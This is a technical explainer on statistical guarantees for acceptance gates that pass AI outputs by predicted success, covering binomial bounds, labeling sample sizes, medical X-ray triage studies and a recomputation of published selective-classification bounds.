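# Finite-sample guarantees on error rates when AI outputs are accepted by predicted success

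## What an acceptance gate is and what a guarantee on it says

An acceptance gate is a rule that lets an AI system's output through when the output's score passes a threshold, and otherwise holds it back or sends it to a person. A company might have a language model draft replies to its customers and use software to give each draft a success score, which is meant to be higher when the draft is more likely to be correct. Drafts that score 0.9 or more go out unreviewed, and an employee reads the rest before sending them. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement at a bank, where a model scores loan applications and the difficult ones go to a banker or to a more complex model.

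The idea of an acceptance gate is much older than language models and goes by several names, including classification with a reject option, selective classification and abstention. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, including how to minimize their error rate for a given rejection rate. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. Chow assumed that the designer knows the probability distribution behind the cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption and asked what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample of labeled cases. Later papers adopted their definitions of coverage and risk.

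Operators of AI systems usually do not know how often the model errs on the cases that pass the gate. They have hundreds or thousands of cases with known correct answers, called the calibration set, and want to state that at most, say, 1% of accepted outputs are wrong.

### Coverage and two error rates

Let A = 1 when the gate accepts an output and A = 0 when it does not, and let L = 1 when the output is wrong and L = 0 when it is correct. Three quantities describe the gate on the traffic it will meet:

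- coverage = P(A = 1), the share of all inputs whose outputs the gate accepts;
- accepted error rate = P(L = 1 | A = 1), the share of accepted outputs that are wrong;
- accept-and-wrong rate = P(L = 1 and A = 1), the share of all inputs that end in an accepted wrong output. It equals the accepted error rate times coverage.

If the company's gate sends out 600 of 1,000 drafts and 12 of those are wrong, coverage is 60%, the accepted error rate is 2% and the accept-and-wrong rate is 1.2%.

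The two error rates are easy to confuse, and the gap between them widens as coverage falls. Suppose the gate accepts only 10% of drafts and the accept-and-wrong rate is 1%. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are sent and 10 of those are wrong, so a customer who gets an unreviewed reply has a 10% chance of getting a wrong one. An operator can also lower the accept-and-wrong rate by accepting fewer drafts, without improving the answers. A model that is wrong 80% of the time meets a 1% limit on this rate if the gate accepts a random 1.25% of its outputs.

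Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the accepted error rate "selective risk" and recommend it for a gate with a fixed threshold, for example to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. They prefer the accept-and-wrong rate, which they call "generalized risk", for comparing whole systems across all thresholds, because it counts undetected failures over every case the system processes. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports accuracy on answered questions, coverage and the accept-and-wrong rate separately, so that readers can check one against the others.

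The difference between the accepted error rate and the accept-and-wrong rate matters more for guarantees. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, write the accepted error rate as E[AL] / E[A] and point out that the denominator, coverage, is unknown. They say that conformal risk control, a widely used family of calibration methods, avoids the denominator by bounding only the expected loss over all inputs. To turn such a bound into one on the accepted error rate, the operator also needs a lower bound on coverage. For example, if the accept-and-wrong rate is at most 1% and coverage is at least 50%, the accepted error rate is at most 2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) argues for bounding the accepted error rate directly, because users see only the answers that the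 system returns.

### Why a good score is not a certificate

A success score can be very informative and still leave the accepted error rate unknown. Researchers often grade scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC averages over all such pairs, whereas a gate with a strict target depends on the few wrong outputs with high scores. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. Twenty of the wrong answers share the highest score with 200 correct ones, and the other 80 score below everything else. The AUROC is a respectable 0.82, but no threshold brings the accepted error rate below 2.2% (20 in 920), and the strictest threshold raises it to 9.1% (20 in 220).

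Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, observed something close to this in real models. One of their scores, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen3 4B, but it was almost exactly zero for a large group of questions that included both correct and wrong answers. They set each threshold at the loosest value for which the observed error rate on the calibration set met the target. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy scores produced error rates on new questions well above the strict targets. The models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently. When a gate accepted no answers, the study's calibration measure used the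 model's base error rate instead, so the results at the strictest targets need some care.

Calibration is a stronger property than good ranking. A score is calibrated if, among outputs with a score of 0.9, 90% are correct. With a perfectly calibrated score, the accepted error rate would be the average of (1 − score) over the accepted outputs. But checking calibration requires labeled cases, and the result has sampling error. Language models are often badly calibrated. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), a single-author preprint on six open-weight models, found average confidence between 74% and 97% on tasks where actual error ranged from 3% to 80%. Gates built on heuristic thresholds missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

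A certificate needs little from the score. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) hope that the score ranks cases sensibly, but their proof assumes nothing about it. A poor score reduces coverage or leaves the certified bound far from the target, but the bound stays valid because it is based on the labeled cases.

### High-probability and average guarantees

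Before calibration, the operator sets a target α, the highest accepted error rate that the certificate allows. The calibration set is a random sample, and a different sample could have led to a different threshold. Any guarantee has to account for this randomness, and there are two common ways to do so.

A high-probability guarantee adds a failure allowance δ, often 5% or 10%. Its form is

P(accepted error rate of the deployed gate > α) ≤ δ,

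and the probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. El-Yaniv and Wiener, like Geifman and El-Yaniv after them, are explicit on this point. Once the operator has drawn the sample and fixed the gate, the gate's error rate is a fixed number, either above α or not.

An average guarantee has no δ. It bounds the mean of the error rate over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn:

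E[accepted error rate of the deployed gate] ≤ α.

Suppose twenty teams each calibrate a gate for the same model with α = 1%. An average guarantee allows ten of the gates to have error rates of 0.2% and the other ten 1.8%, since the mean is 1%. Under a high-probability guarantee with δ = 5%, at most one of the twenty gates would exceed 1% on average, but the guarantee doesn't limit by how much.

The allowance δ also does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. If an operator tests a hundred gates whose true accepted error rates are all 3%, with α = 1% and δ = 5%, up to five of them may receive a certificate on average, and all of those certificates would be false. Neither guarantee applies to any single output, so 1 − δ is not the probability that a particular reply is correct.

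A method's formula shows which guarantee it offers, but its name is a poor guide. Kotte uses the name conformal risk control for a procedure with a high-probability guarantee on accepted outputs, while Yu and Liu use it for a bound on expected loss over all inputs.

### The exact binomial bound

The standard tool for a high-probability guarantee starts from a simple question: which error rates would make this few errors improbable?

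Fix the gate and run it on labeled cases that played no part in building it. Suppose the gate accepts n of them and k of those are wrong. If the true accepted error rate is p and the cases are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k errors or fewer is

C(n, 0)·(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1)·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. This probability falls steadily as p rises. At some value of p it equals δ. For every larger p, a result as good as the one observed would have had a probability below δ, and the operator rules those rates out. The value at which the sum equals δ is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. The bound falls below the true rate only when the sample contains unusually few errors, an event with a probability of at most δ. If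 the bound is no greater than α, the operator can issue the certificate.

If 50 accepted cases include one error and δ = 5%, the data do not exclude a true error rate of 5%, which would yield one error or none in 28% of such samples. A true rate of 10% would do so in only 3.4%. The bound is the value of p at which this probability equals δ, here 9.1%, although the observed error rate is 2%. With no errors in 50, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), or 5.8%. Bounding the error rate at 1% takes hundreds of accepted cases. Simpler formulas give looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the fact that errors are rare, gives 19.3% for one error in 50. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who take the equation from earlier work by Gascuel and Caraux, describe its numerical solution as the tightest possible bound in this setting.

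The number of accepted cases, n, is itself random because it varies with the calibration set. Geifman and El-Yaniv handle this by conditioning on n. Given n, the accepted cases are independent draws from the accepted part of the traffic, so the bound fails with probability at most δ for each n and therefore overall. *Learn then Test* (2021), a general framework for such certificates, likewise computes the error only on the cases that pass the threshold and tests it with the same binomial tail. Labeled cases that the gate rejects do not tighten the bound on the accepted error rate.

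### The least a gate must hold back

Before labeling anything for a certificate, an operator can work out whether the target is within reach at a tolerable cost in coverage. Let μ be the base error rate, the share of all the model's outputs that are wrong, and let c be coverage. Accepted outputs contribute at most α·c to the errors, because the gate must meet its target. Held-back outputs contribute at most 1 − c, which happens if all of them are wrong. Therefore

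μ ≤ α·c + (1 − c), and so 1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

For a base error of 24% and a target of 10%, the gate must hold back at least 0.14 / 0.90 = 15.6% of cases. In a batch of 1,000 with 240 wrong outputs, it would have to stop 156 wrong outputs and no correct ones to leave 84 errors among 844 accepted outputs. Kotte, who derives the formula as a feasibility test, takes these figures from a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names of people, places and organizations from news text. A 3-billion-parameter model with a base error of 42% on the same task must hold back at least 35.6%. Error on this task is a graded score between 0 and 1, for which the same algebra works. For open-domain questions with a base error of about 80%, the minimum is 78.2%. If the base error is below the target, the minimum is zero.

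The floor does not depend on the score, the calibration method or the number of labels. Real gates rarely come close to it because they also stop some correct outputs. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, a variant of a self-questioning method referred about 100 questions per model for review, and the baseline model had answered only 31.3% of those wrongly. Certifying the error rate makes a gate stop still more outputs, because the upper bound on the error rate has to fit under α, not just the error rate itself.

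If an operator can put a price on both mistakes and reviews, Chow's rule is to hold back an output whenever the expected cost of accepting it exceeds the cost of reviewing it. If a wrong reply costs $50 and a review costs $2, the employee should read every draft with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. This rule ranks inputs by their conditional risk, the expected loss given the input, and accepts those below a threshold, with cases exactly at the threshold possibly decided at random. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same form of rule is best when the operator sets no prices and instead wants the highest coverage under a cap on the accepted error rate, or the lowest accepted error rate at a given coverage. These results assume that the conditional risk is known. A success score is an attempt to estimate it, or at least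 to rank cases in the same order.

### What the guarantees assume

The binomial bound and its relatives need no model of how the AI system works or why it fails. They do need the following:

- The calibration cases come from the traffic that the gate will meet in use. When Kotte moved gates from one dataset to another on which the model's base error exceeded the target, the accepted error rate broke the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Yu and Liu claim no protection against such shifts for their certificate.
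- The cases are independent, or at least exchangeable, which means that reordering the calibration and deployment cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Many average guarantees need only exchangeability, while the binomial calculation needs independence. Fifty error-free cases give a bound of 5.8% at δ = 5%, but if they are ten questions each reworded five times, they may be worth little more than ten cases, for which the bound is 25.9%.
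- The labels are correct. If the people or programs that label the cases overlook one wrong output in five, and never mark a correct output as wrong, a certificate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of 1.25%.
- The operator fixes the gate before the test, or corrects the bound for having chosen among several gates on the same data. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does the former: it picks two thresholds on one part of the data, freezes them, and computes Clopper–Pearson bounds on another part. Because it certifies two risks at once, it allows each a 5% chance of failure so that both bounds hold together with 90% probability. An operator who tries many thresholds on one calibration set and quotes the ordinary bound for the best of them has no guarantee, since the winner may owe its place to luck.

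## How many labeled cases a 1% error claim needs

Suppose the company that drafts its customer replies with a language model has fixed its gate's threshold, and the gate accepts 40% of drafts. The company wants to certify with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the replies it sends unreviewed are wrong, so α is 1% and δ is 5%. It has to choose both numbers itself. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reviewed AI regulation in the European Union, China and the United States and found no major framework that puts a number on acceptable risk.

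### A plan that allows no errors

In the simplest plan, the company draws n accepted drafts at random, an employee checks each one, and the company issues the certificate only if all n are correct. If the true accepted error rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a gate that misses the target, p is above 1% and the probability is below 0.99ⁿ. The company therefore needs an n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 5%. Taking logarithms gives

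n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α) = (−2.9957) / (−0.01005) = 298.07,

which rounds up to 299 accepted drafts.

For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/α. Equivalently, n cases without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. For 299 cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.003% and the exact formula gives 0.997%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrives at 299 for safety test prompts and traces the formula to a 1983 paper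 by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra cases compared with tightening the target. At δ = 10% the plan takes 230 cases, and at δ = 1% it takes 459. At δ = 5%, halving the target to 0.5% doubles the number from 299 to 598, and a target of 0.1% needs 2,995. Reliability engineers use the same calculation for batches of manufactured parts. The documentation for the Python library reliability includes the 0.1% example and a warning that a single failure during the test voids the plan. A later section covers the problems specific to targets far below 0.1%.

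### Plans that allow some errors

For a plan that allows k errors, the exact binomial bound gives the smallest n at which a gate with a 1% error rate would produce k errors or fewer at most 5% of the time. The accepted cases needed at δ = 5% are:

| Errors in the sample | Target 1% | Target 0.5% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 947 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,258 | 6,294 |
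| 3 | 773 | 1,549 | 7,752 |

At the 1% target, allowing one error in the sample requires 174 more cases than allowing none. Allowing a second requires another 155, and a third another 145. The increments approach 100 as the sample grows, because a 1% error rate produces one error per 100 cases on average. The observed error rate always has to stay below the target, but the gap narrows in larger samples. A sample of 473 can contain one error (0.2%) and still support the claim, and a sample of 10,000 can contain 83 (0.83%).

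The numbers in the table assume that there is a single gate and that the company picks its row before it looks at any labels. A company that tries several thresholds on the same data needs a further correction, which the next section explains.

### The chance that a good gate passes

The certificate is valid with 299 cases, but validity only limits how often a bad gate passes. Suppose the true error rate among accepted drafts is 0.5%, half the target. The chance that 299 accepted drafts contain no error is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22.3%, so about 78% of the time the company would fail to certify a gate that meets its target.

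A gate that fails in this way may still meet its target. One error in 299 cases gives an observed rate of 0.33% and an upper bound of 1.58%, so the sample is compatible with a true rate above 1% or well below it.

Larger samples with some errors allowed raise the chance of passing. In the exact calculation, the number of errors allowed in n cases is the largest c for which a gate with a 1% error rate would make c errors or fewer at most 5% of the time. The chance of passing is then the probability that a gate with a 0.5% error rate makes c errors or fewer. This is 31.5% with 473 cases and one allowed error, 46.0% with 773 cases and three allowed errors, and 79.5% with 1,818 cases and 11 allowed errors. Planners of clinical trials often aim for 80%. The smallest sample that reaches 80% has 1,941 cases and 12 allowed errors, which gives an 81.9% chance of passing.

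| True accepted error rate | Chance that 299 cases contain no error | Smallest plan with an 80% chance of passing | Errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 473 cases | 1 | 92% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 628 cases | 2 | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 1,941 cases | 12 | 82% |

The chance of passing can fall as n grows. A sample of 2,000 cases still allows only 12 errors, so it passes 79.2% of the time, less often than a sample of 1,941. If the true rate is 0.8%, the company needs roughly 14,000 accepted cases for an 80% chance of passing.

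The company doesn't know the true error rate when it plans the test. A small pilot sample can give a rough estimate, but the company then has to leave the pilot cases out of the certificate or correct for having looked at them. It is often easier to raise the threshold before the test. The gate then accepts fewer drafts, and if the score ranks drafts sensibly, the true error rate falls further below the target.

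### Labeling only what the gate accepts

The sample sizes above count accepted cases. If the company labels a random sample of all drafts and the gate accepts 40% of them, it must label 299 / 0.4 = 748 drafts to get 299 accepted ones on average. About half the time it will get fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 299, it must label about 805. The plan with an 80% chance of passing needs 1,941 accepted drafts, which means labeling 4,853 on average.

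The company can avoid most of this work by running the gate on unlabeled drafts and having an employee check only the accepted ones. This is possible because the gate doesn't use a draft's label to accept or reject it, and the bound stays the same. At three minutes per draft, checking 1,941 accepted drafts takes 97 hours, against 243 hours for 4,853 drafts. But without labels on rejected drafts, the company can't tell how many correct replies the gate holds back, or how many errors a lower threshold would let through.

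Research datasets of ordinary size can have too few labels for strict targets. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applies the binomial test to gates built on small, fast models that return a score instead of text. Such a gate might decide whether to let a user's message through to a chatbot. When Messoudi and Mansar set thresholds by trusting the scores or by the observed error rate alone, the error rate on test data exceeded the target in about half of the settings. With the binomial test at δ = 10%, it did so in 7.8%. Some of these overshoots are noise, because the test sets hold only 250 to 1,050 cases, so the figures do not directly estimate how often a gate's true error rate exceeds the target.

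Their strictest target was 5%, for which 45 accepted cases without an error are enough at δ = 10%. A 1% target would have required 230 such cases. One of their datasets, of recorded AI agent actions, has 250 calibration cases, almost half of them unsafe. Even a gate that accepted every safe case and no unsafe one would have accepted only about 130.

### Labeling in stages

If an employee finds one error among the first 299 drafts, continuing to 473, the number the table gives for one error, breaks the guarantee. A gate with an error rate just above 1% passes the first check about 5.0% of the time. If the company checks again at 473 after a failure, the gate's chance of passing at least one check is 7.6%. Further checks at 628 and 773 raise it to 9.3% and then 10.7%, more than twice the stated allowance. With no limit on the number of checks, a gate at the 1% border would eventually pass.

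The company can keep the option to continue if it pays for it in advance. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of planned checks. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and the table for the 1% target changes as follows:

| Errors so far | Cases for a single check | Cases when four checks share δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 437 |
| 1 | 473 | 636 |
| 2 | 628 | 810 |
| 3 | 773 | 971 |

The whole procedure then certifies a gate with a true error rate above 1% at most 5% of the time. A gate that makes no errors now needs 437 labeled cases to pass instead of 299, and a gate that makes one error can still pass at 636.

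Another correction allows a check after every label. The company picks an error rate that it hopes the gate has, say 0.5%, and keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each correct draft multiplies the product by 0.995 / 0.99, about 1.005, and each wrong draft multiplies it by 0.005 / 0.01, or one half. The company issues the certificate if the product ever reaches 1/δ = 20. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. By Ville's inequality, the product then has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20.

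Without errors, the product reaches 20 after 595 drafts, about twice as many as the single check needs, and each error adds about 139 drafts. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the company eventually certifies the gate, after about 1,940 labels on average. If the true rate is 0.2%, the average is about 820. A poor guess of the hoped-for rate delays certification or prevents it, but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

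Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result at one error rate divided by its probability at the other. Kaur uses the same ratio to weigh test runs without errors. When the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, it takes 138 error-free cases to halve the odds in favor of 1%, and 458 to cut them to a tenth. The simple plan's 299 error-free cases cut them by a factor of 4.5. Those cases rule out 1% at the 5% level, but they are not overwhelming evidence that the rate is as low as 0.5%.

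### Finite batches

The calculations so far concern the long-run error rate of a source that keeps producing drafts. Sometimes the company instead has a finite batch, such as 1,000 accepted replies for a single mailing, and wants to certify that at most 1% of them are wrong. It samples without replacement, so each check leaves fewer unchecked replies that could contain an error. The number of errors in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial.

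At most 10 wrong replies in 1,000 meet the target, so the company has to rule out 11 or more. If the batch contains 11 wrong replies, the probability that a random sample of n misses them all is

(989/1000) · (988/999) · … · ((990 − n)/(1001 − n)),

with n factors. It falls below 5% at n = 238. For a batch of 100 replies the company needs 78 clean checks, for 300 replies 158, and for 10,000 replies 291. Above that, the batch size hardly matters and the number settles at 299.

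Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, compared two formulas that Sandia National Laboratories used to decide how many weapons to test from the American nuclear stockpile. For a stockpile of 100 weapons, with 90% confidence in 95% reliability, they gave 37 and 32 tests. At that confidence, 37 clean tests rule out five or more defective weapons, while 32 rule out only six or more. Darby treats the smaller figure as incorrect, though it is enough to claim "at most five in 100", but not "fewer than five". Under his stricter convention, the batch of 1,000 replies needs 258 checks instead of 238.

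His report also warns about the untested items. If 37 of 100 weapons are tested, all pass, and the test destroys them, any remaining defects are among the other 63. Five defects there would mean a reliability of only about 92%. Likewise, after 238 clean checks in the mailing, up to 10 wrong replies could remain among the 762 unchecked ones, a rate of 1.3%. A company that wants the 1% claim to cover the unchecked replies needs 348 clean checks, more than the 299 for an unlimited source.

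### Hoeffding's inequality and Bayesian bounds

Many papers on AI certification use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial calculation. It puts the upper limit at the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With no errors, the limit reaches 1% only when n is at least ln(1/δ) / (2α²), which is 14,979 cases, about 50 times as many as the binomial calculation requires. At a target of 0.1%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million cases, while the binomial calculation requires 2,995.

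Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the errors except that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so it must also hold for error rates near 50%, where outcomes vary most. The variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0099 at p = 1%, so at low rates the inequality allows for far more sampling noise than there is. For example, a gate with a 1% error rate produces 299 cases in a row without an error with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%, but Hoeffding's bound on that probability is exp(−2nα²), or 94%. The gap widens as the target gets stricter because Hoeffding's exponent contains α² where the exact one contains roughly α.

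A refinement of Hoeffding's inequality, called the Chernoff or relative-entropy bound, fixes most of this. With zero errors it gives exactly (1 − α)ⁿ and the same 299 cases as the binomial calculation, and with one error it requires about 570 cases instead of 473. But for right-or-wrong labels there is no reason to use anything other than the binomial calculation, which any statistics package can do. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for graded scores. Levy and Perl propose it for a certification method that averages robustness scores over many inputs, where the binomial formula doesn't apply. Bounds that use the observed variance are usually tighter than Hoeffding's for such averages.

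A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the error rate before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the posterior probability of a rate above α after n clean cases is (1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹. The company then needs 298 clean cases, one fewer than before, and every other row of the table also drops by one. With the Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight on very low and very high rates, it needs only 191.

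An informative prior can reduce the number of labeled cases much more. Suppose error rates at the company's earlier gates averaged 0.5%, and the company describes them with a prior density proportional to (1 − p)¹⁹⁸. This prior counts like 199 clean cases, so 100 more are enough to support the claim.

The smaller samples support a different, Bayesian claim that the gate's error rate is at most 1% with 95% probability, given the prior. This claim does not limit how often a gate with a bad error rate passes. A gate with a true rate of 1% passes the 191-case plan 14.7% of the time and the 100-case plan 36.6% of the time. But if the prior correctly describes the gates that the company builds, the posterior gives the probability that a certified gate is bad, which the allowance δ does not. The choice between the two claims depends on whether the company can defend its prior to the people who rely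 on the certificate. An auditor who doubts that the new gate resembles the old ones has no reason to count the prior's 199 imaginary cases as evidence.

### Software that signs off normal chest X-rays

Radiology uses gates of this kind. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, studied software that gives each X-ray an abnormality score and issues a report without a radiologist when the score is low enough. The software processed 4,654 X-rays over six weeks at two groups of English hospitals. The researchers counted 930 as accepted, and auditing radiologists found 36 of those abnormal.

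The study's "discrepancy rate" of 0.77% is the accept-and-wrong rate, or 36 errors among all 4,654 X-rays. The accepted error rate is 36 of the 930 accepted X-rays, or 3.9%, with an exact upper bound of 5.1% at 95% confidence. This matches the study's report that 96% of the accepted X-rays were normal. A reader who mistook 0.77% for the accepted error rate would wrongly conclude that the gate meets a 1% target.

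Whether the 930 X-rays support a 1% claim depends on what counts as an error. The 36 errors include nine images of poor quality and ten with old or harmless changes in the bones. Under a looser definition, closer to what the hospitals' clinicians would report, 22 errors remain and the upper bound on the error rate is 3.4%. The auditors judged none of the 36 to be a possible sign of serious illness, and with no errors of that kind in 930 X-rays, the bound is 0.32%. The X-rays therefore support a 1% claim about serious findings but not about abnormalities in general.

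Several features of the study weaken even the favorable reading. Its authors worked for the manufacturer or held its stock. Each image had a label from only one radiologist, and one radiologist labeled 84% of the images. The researchers later reset the thresholds to make each site accept 20% of X-rays, so the 930 are not exactly the ones the software signed off in use. Some patients contributed more than one X-ray, and a later section covers such dependent cases.

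In a Finnish study, whether a 1% error claim holds also depends on how errors are defined. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran a commercial program on 9,579 earlier X-rays from primary care in Oulu. It classified 1,701 as normal. The original radiologists had described something abnormal in 156 of these, but two radiologists reread them and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant or overdiagnosed. The nine remaining errors give a rate of 0.53% and an upper bound of 0.92%, just inside a 1% target. If all 156 disagreements counted as errors, the rate would be 9.2%. The two radiologists didn't reread the images that the program and the original report both called normal, so neither count includes abnormalities that both missed.

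Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested another program on a much larger sample, running it for a year at five British hospital sites without letting its results affect care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses. The study estimates a miss rate of 0.05%, again as a share of all X-rays. Among accepted X-rays, the rate is 0.25%, with an upper bound of 0.34%.

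In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven studies of autonomous chest X-ray software. Where a study did not report its counts, they calculated them from its accuracy figures. By these counts, five studies have error rates below 1% among accepted X-rays. Three of them have more than 300,000 accepted X-rays each, with error rates of about 0.1% and upper bounds far below 1%. The other two, from East Kent in England and from South Korea, have samples too small to support a 1% claim.

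| X-rays and what counts as an error | Accepted | Errors | Accepted error rate | Upper bound, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, any abnormality | 930 | 36 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Smith and colleagues, looser definition | 930 | 22 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Smith and colleagues, possible serious illness | 930 | 0 | 0% | 0.32% |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues, after rereading | 1,701 | 9 | 0.53% | 0.92% |
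| Storey and colleagues, clinically significant | 12,422 | 31 | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Hospitals in East Kent, from the review | 390 | 3 | 0.77% | 2.0% |
| Korean health screening, from the review | 2,526 | 18 | 0.71% | 1.05% |

With three errors, the East Kent study would have needed 773 accepted X-rays to support a 1% error claim, but it had about half that many. The Korean study, with 18 errors, would have needed a sample of 2,665, which is 139 more than it had.

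## Image classifiers held to a fixed error rate, 2017 to 2021

The sample sizes in the previous section apply to a gate whose threshold the company fixed before the test. Most operators don't know a good threshold in advance and want to use the same labeled cases to find one and certify it. Researchers worked out how to do this on image classifiers, for which there are large public collections of labeled pictures.

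Choosing the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target does not guarantee that the true error rate does, because the observed rate may be low by chance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) studied this method for detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images. In the paper's synthetic trials, the method exceeded the declared error limit 49% to 73% of the time.

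### The 2017 search by halving

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a search that tests only a few thresholds and corrects its guarantee for the number tested. It starts from a trained classifier and a success score. They used the softmax response, which is the network's highest class probability, and compared it with a score based on how much the answer varies when the network is run several times with random units switched off. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a gate that accepted 60% of the images had an error rate of 10% on them with the softmax response and more than 20% with the alternative.

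Their algorithm takes m calibration images, a target and a failure allowance δ, and works as follows:

1. Sort the images by score, from lowest to highest.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle image, so that the gate accepts the upper half.
3. Count the errors among the accepted images and compute the exact binomial bound with an allowance of δ/k instead of δ. Here k is log₂ m rounded up, the number of steps in the search.
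4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it. Either way, the new threshold lies in the middle of the range that the search has not yet ruled out.
5. After k steps, return the last gate and its bound.

With 5,000 images, k is 13, so the algorithm tests 13 gates. The first accepts 2,500 images, and the second accepts 3,750 if the first passed and 1,250 if it did not. Each gate's error bound fails with probability at most δ/13, so the chance that any of the 13 fails is meant to be at most δ. The algorithm returns the last gate even if it did not pass, so the operator still has to compare the returned bound with the target.

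Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to a strict 0.1%. They used half of each dataset's validation images for the search and the other half to check the result. Their main result is for ImageNet with the "top-5" rule, which counts an answer as correct if the true category is among the network's five best guesses. With a target error rate of 2%, the gate for the ResNet-50 network accepted 59.4% of new images, with an error rate of 1.89% on those it accepted. They describe this as a 2% error guaranteed with 99.9% probability.

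They also ran the search on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a network that misclassified 6.5% of the validation images. To meet a 1% error target, the gate had to hold back at least 5.5% of such images, and it held back about 21%.

### Recomputing the printed bounds

The printed bounds are lower than those the algorithm's formula gives. For the 1% target, the paper reports an error rate of 0.79% and a coverage of 78.22% on the calibration half of CIFAR-10, which is 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images out of 5,000. With δ = 0.1% divided across 13 search steps, the exact binomial bound is 1.48%, but the table in the version of June 2, 2017 gives 0.99%. The number of search steps does not explain the gap, because the bound is 1.34% with δ undivided and still 1.07% for a single test with δ = 5%.

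The same calculation for all six CIFAR-10 targets gives:

| Target | Coverage on new images | Error rate on new images | Printed bound | Bound from the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 2.98% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 3.99% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% | 6.00% | 6.6% |

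None of the six gates meets its target error rate with the stated confidence. For the headline ImageNet result, 269 errors among about 14,845 accepted images give an upper bound of 2.27% on the error rate, above the 2% target.

The printed bounds may come from a numerical search that stopped too early. Up to rounding, every bound for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 equals r + (1 − r)/2ʲ, where r is the observed error rate and j is a whole number. For the 1% row, j is 9, and 0.793% + 0.194% gives the printed 0.99%. The equation for the binomial bound has no simple solution, so software usually finds it by repeatedly halving an interval, here the one between r and 1. A program that kept taking the lower half and stopped too early would produce exactly these values. This is an inference from the table, and the program may have gone wrong in some other way.

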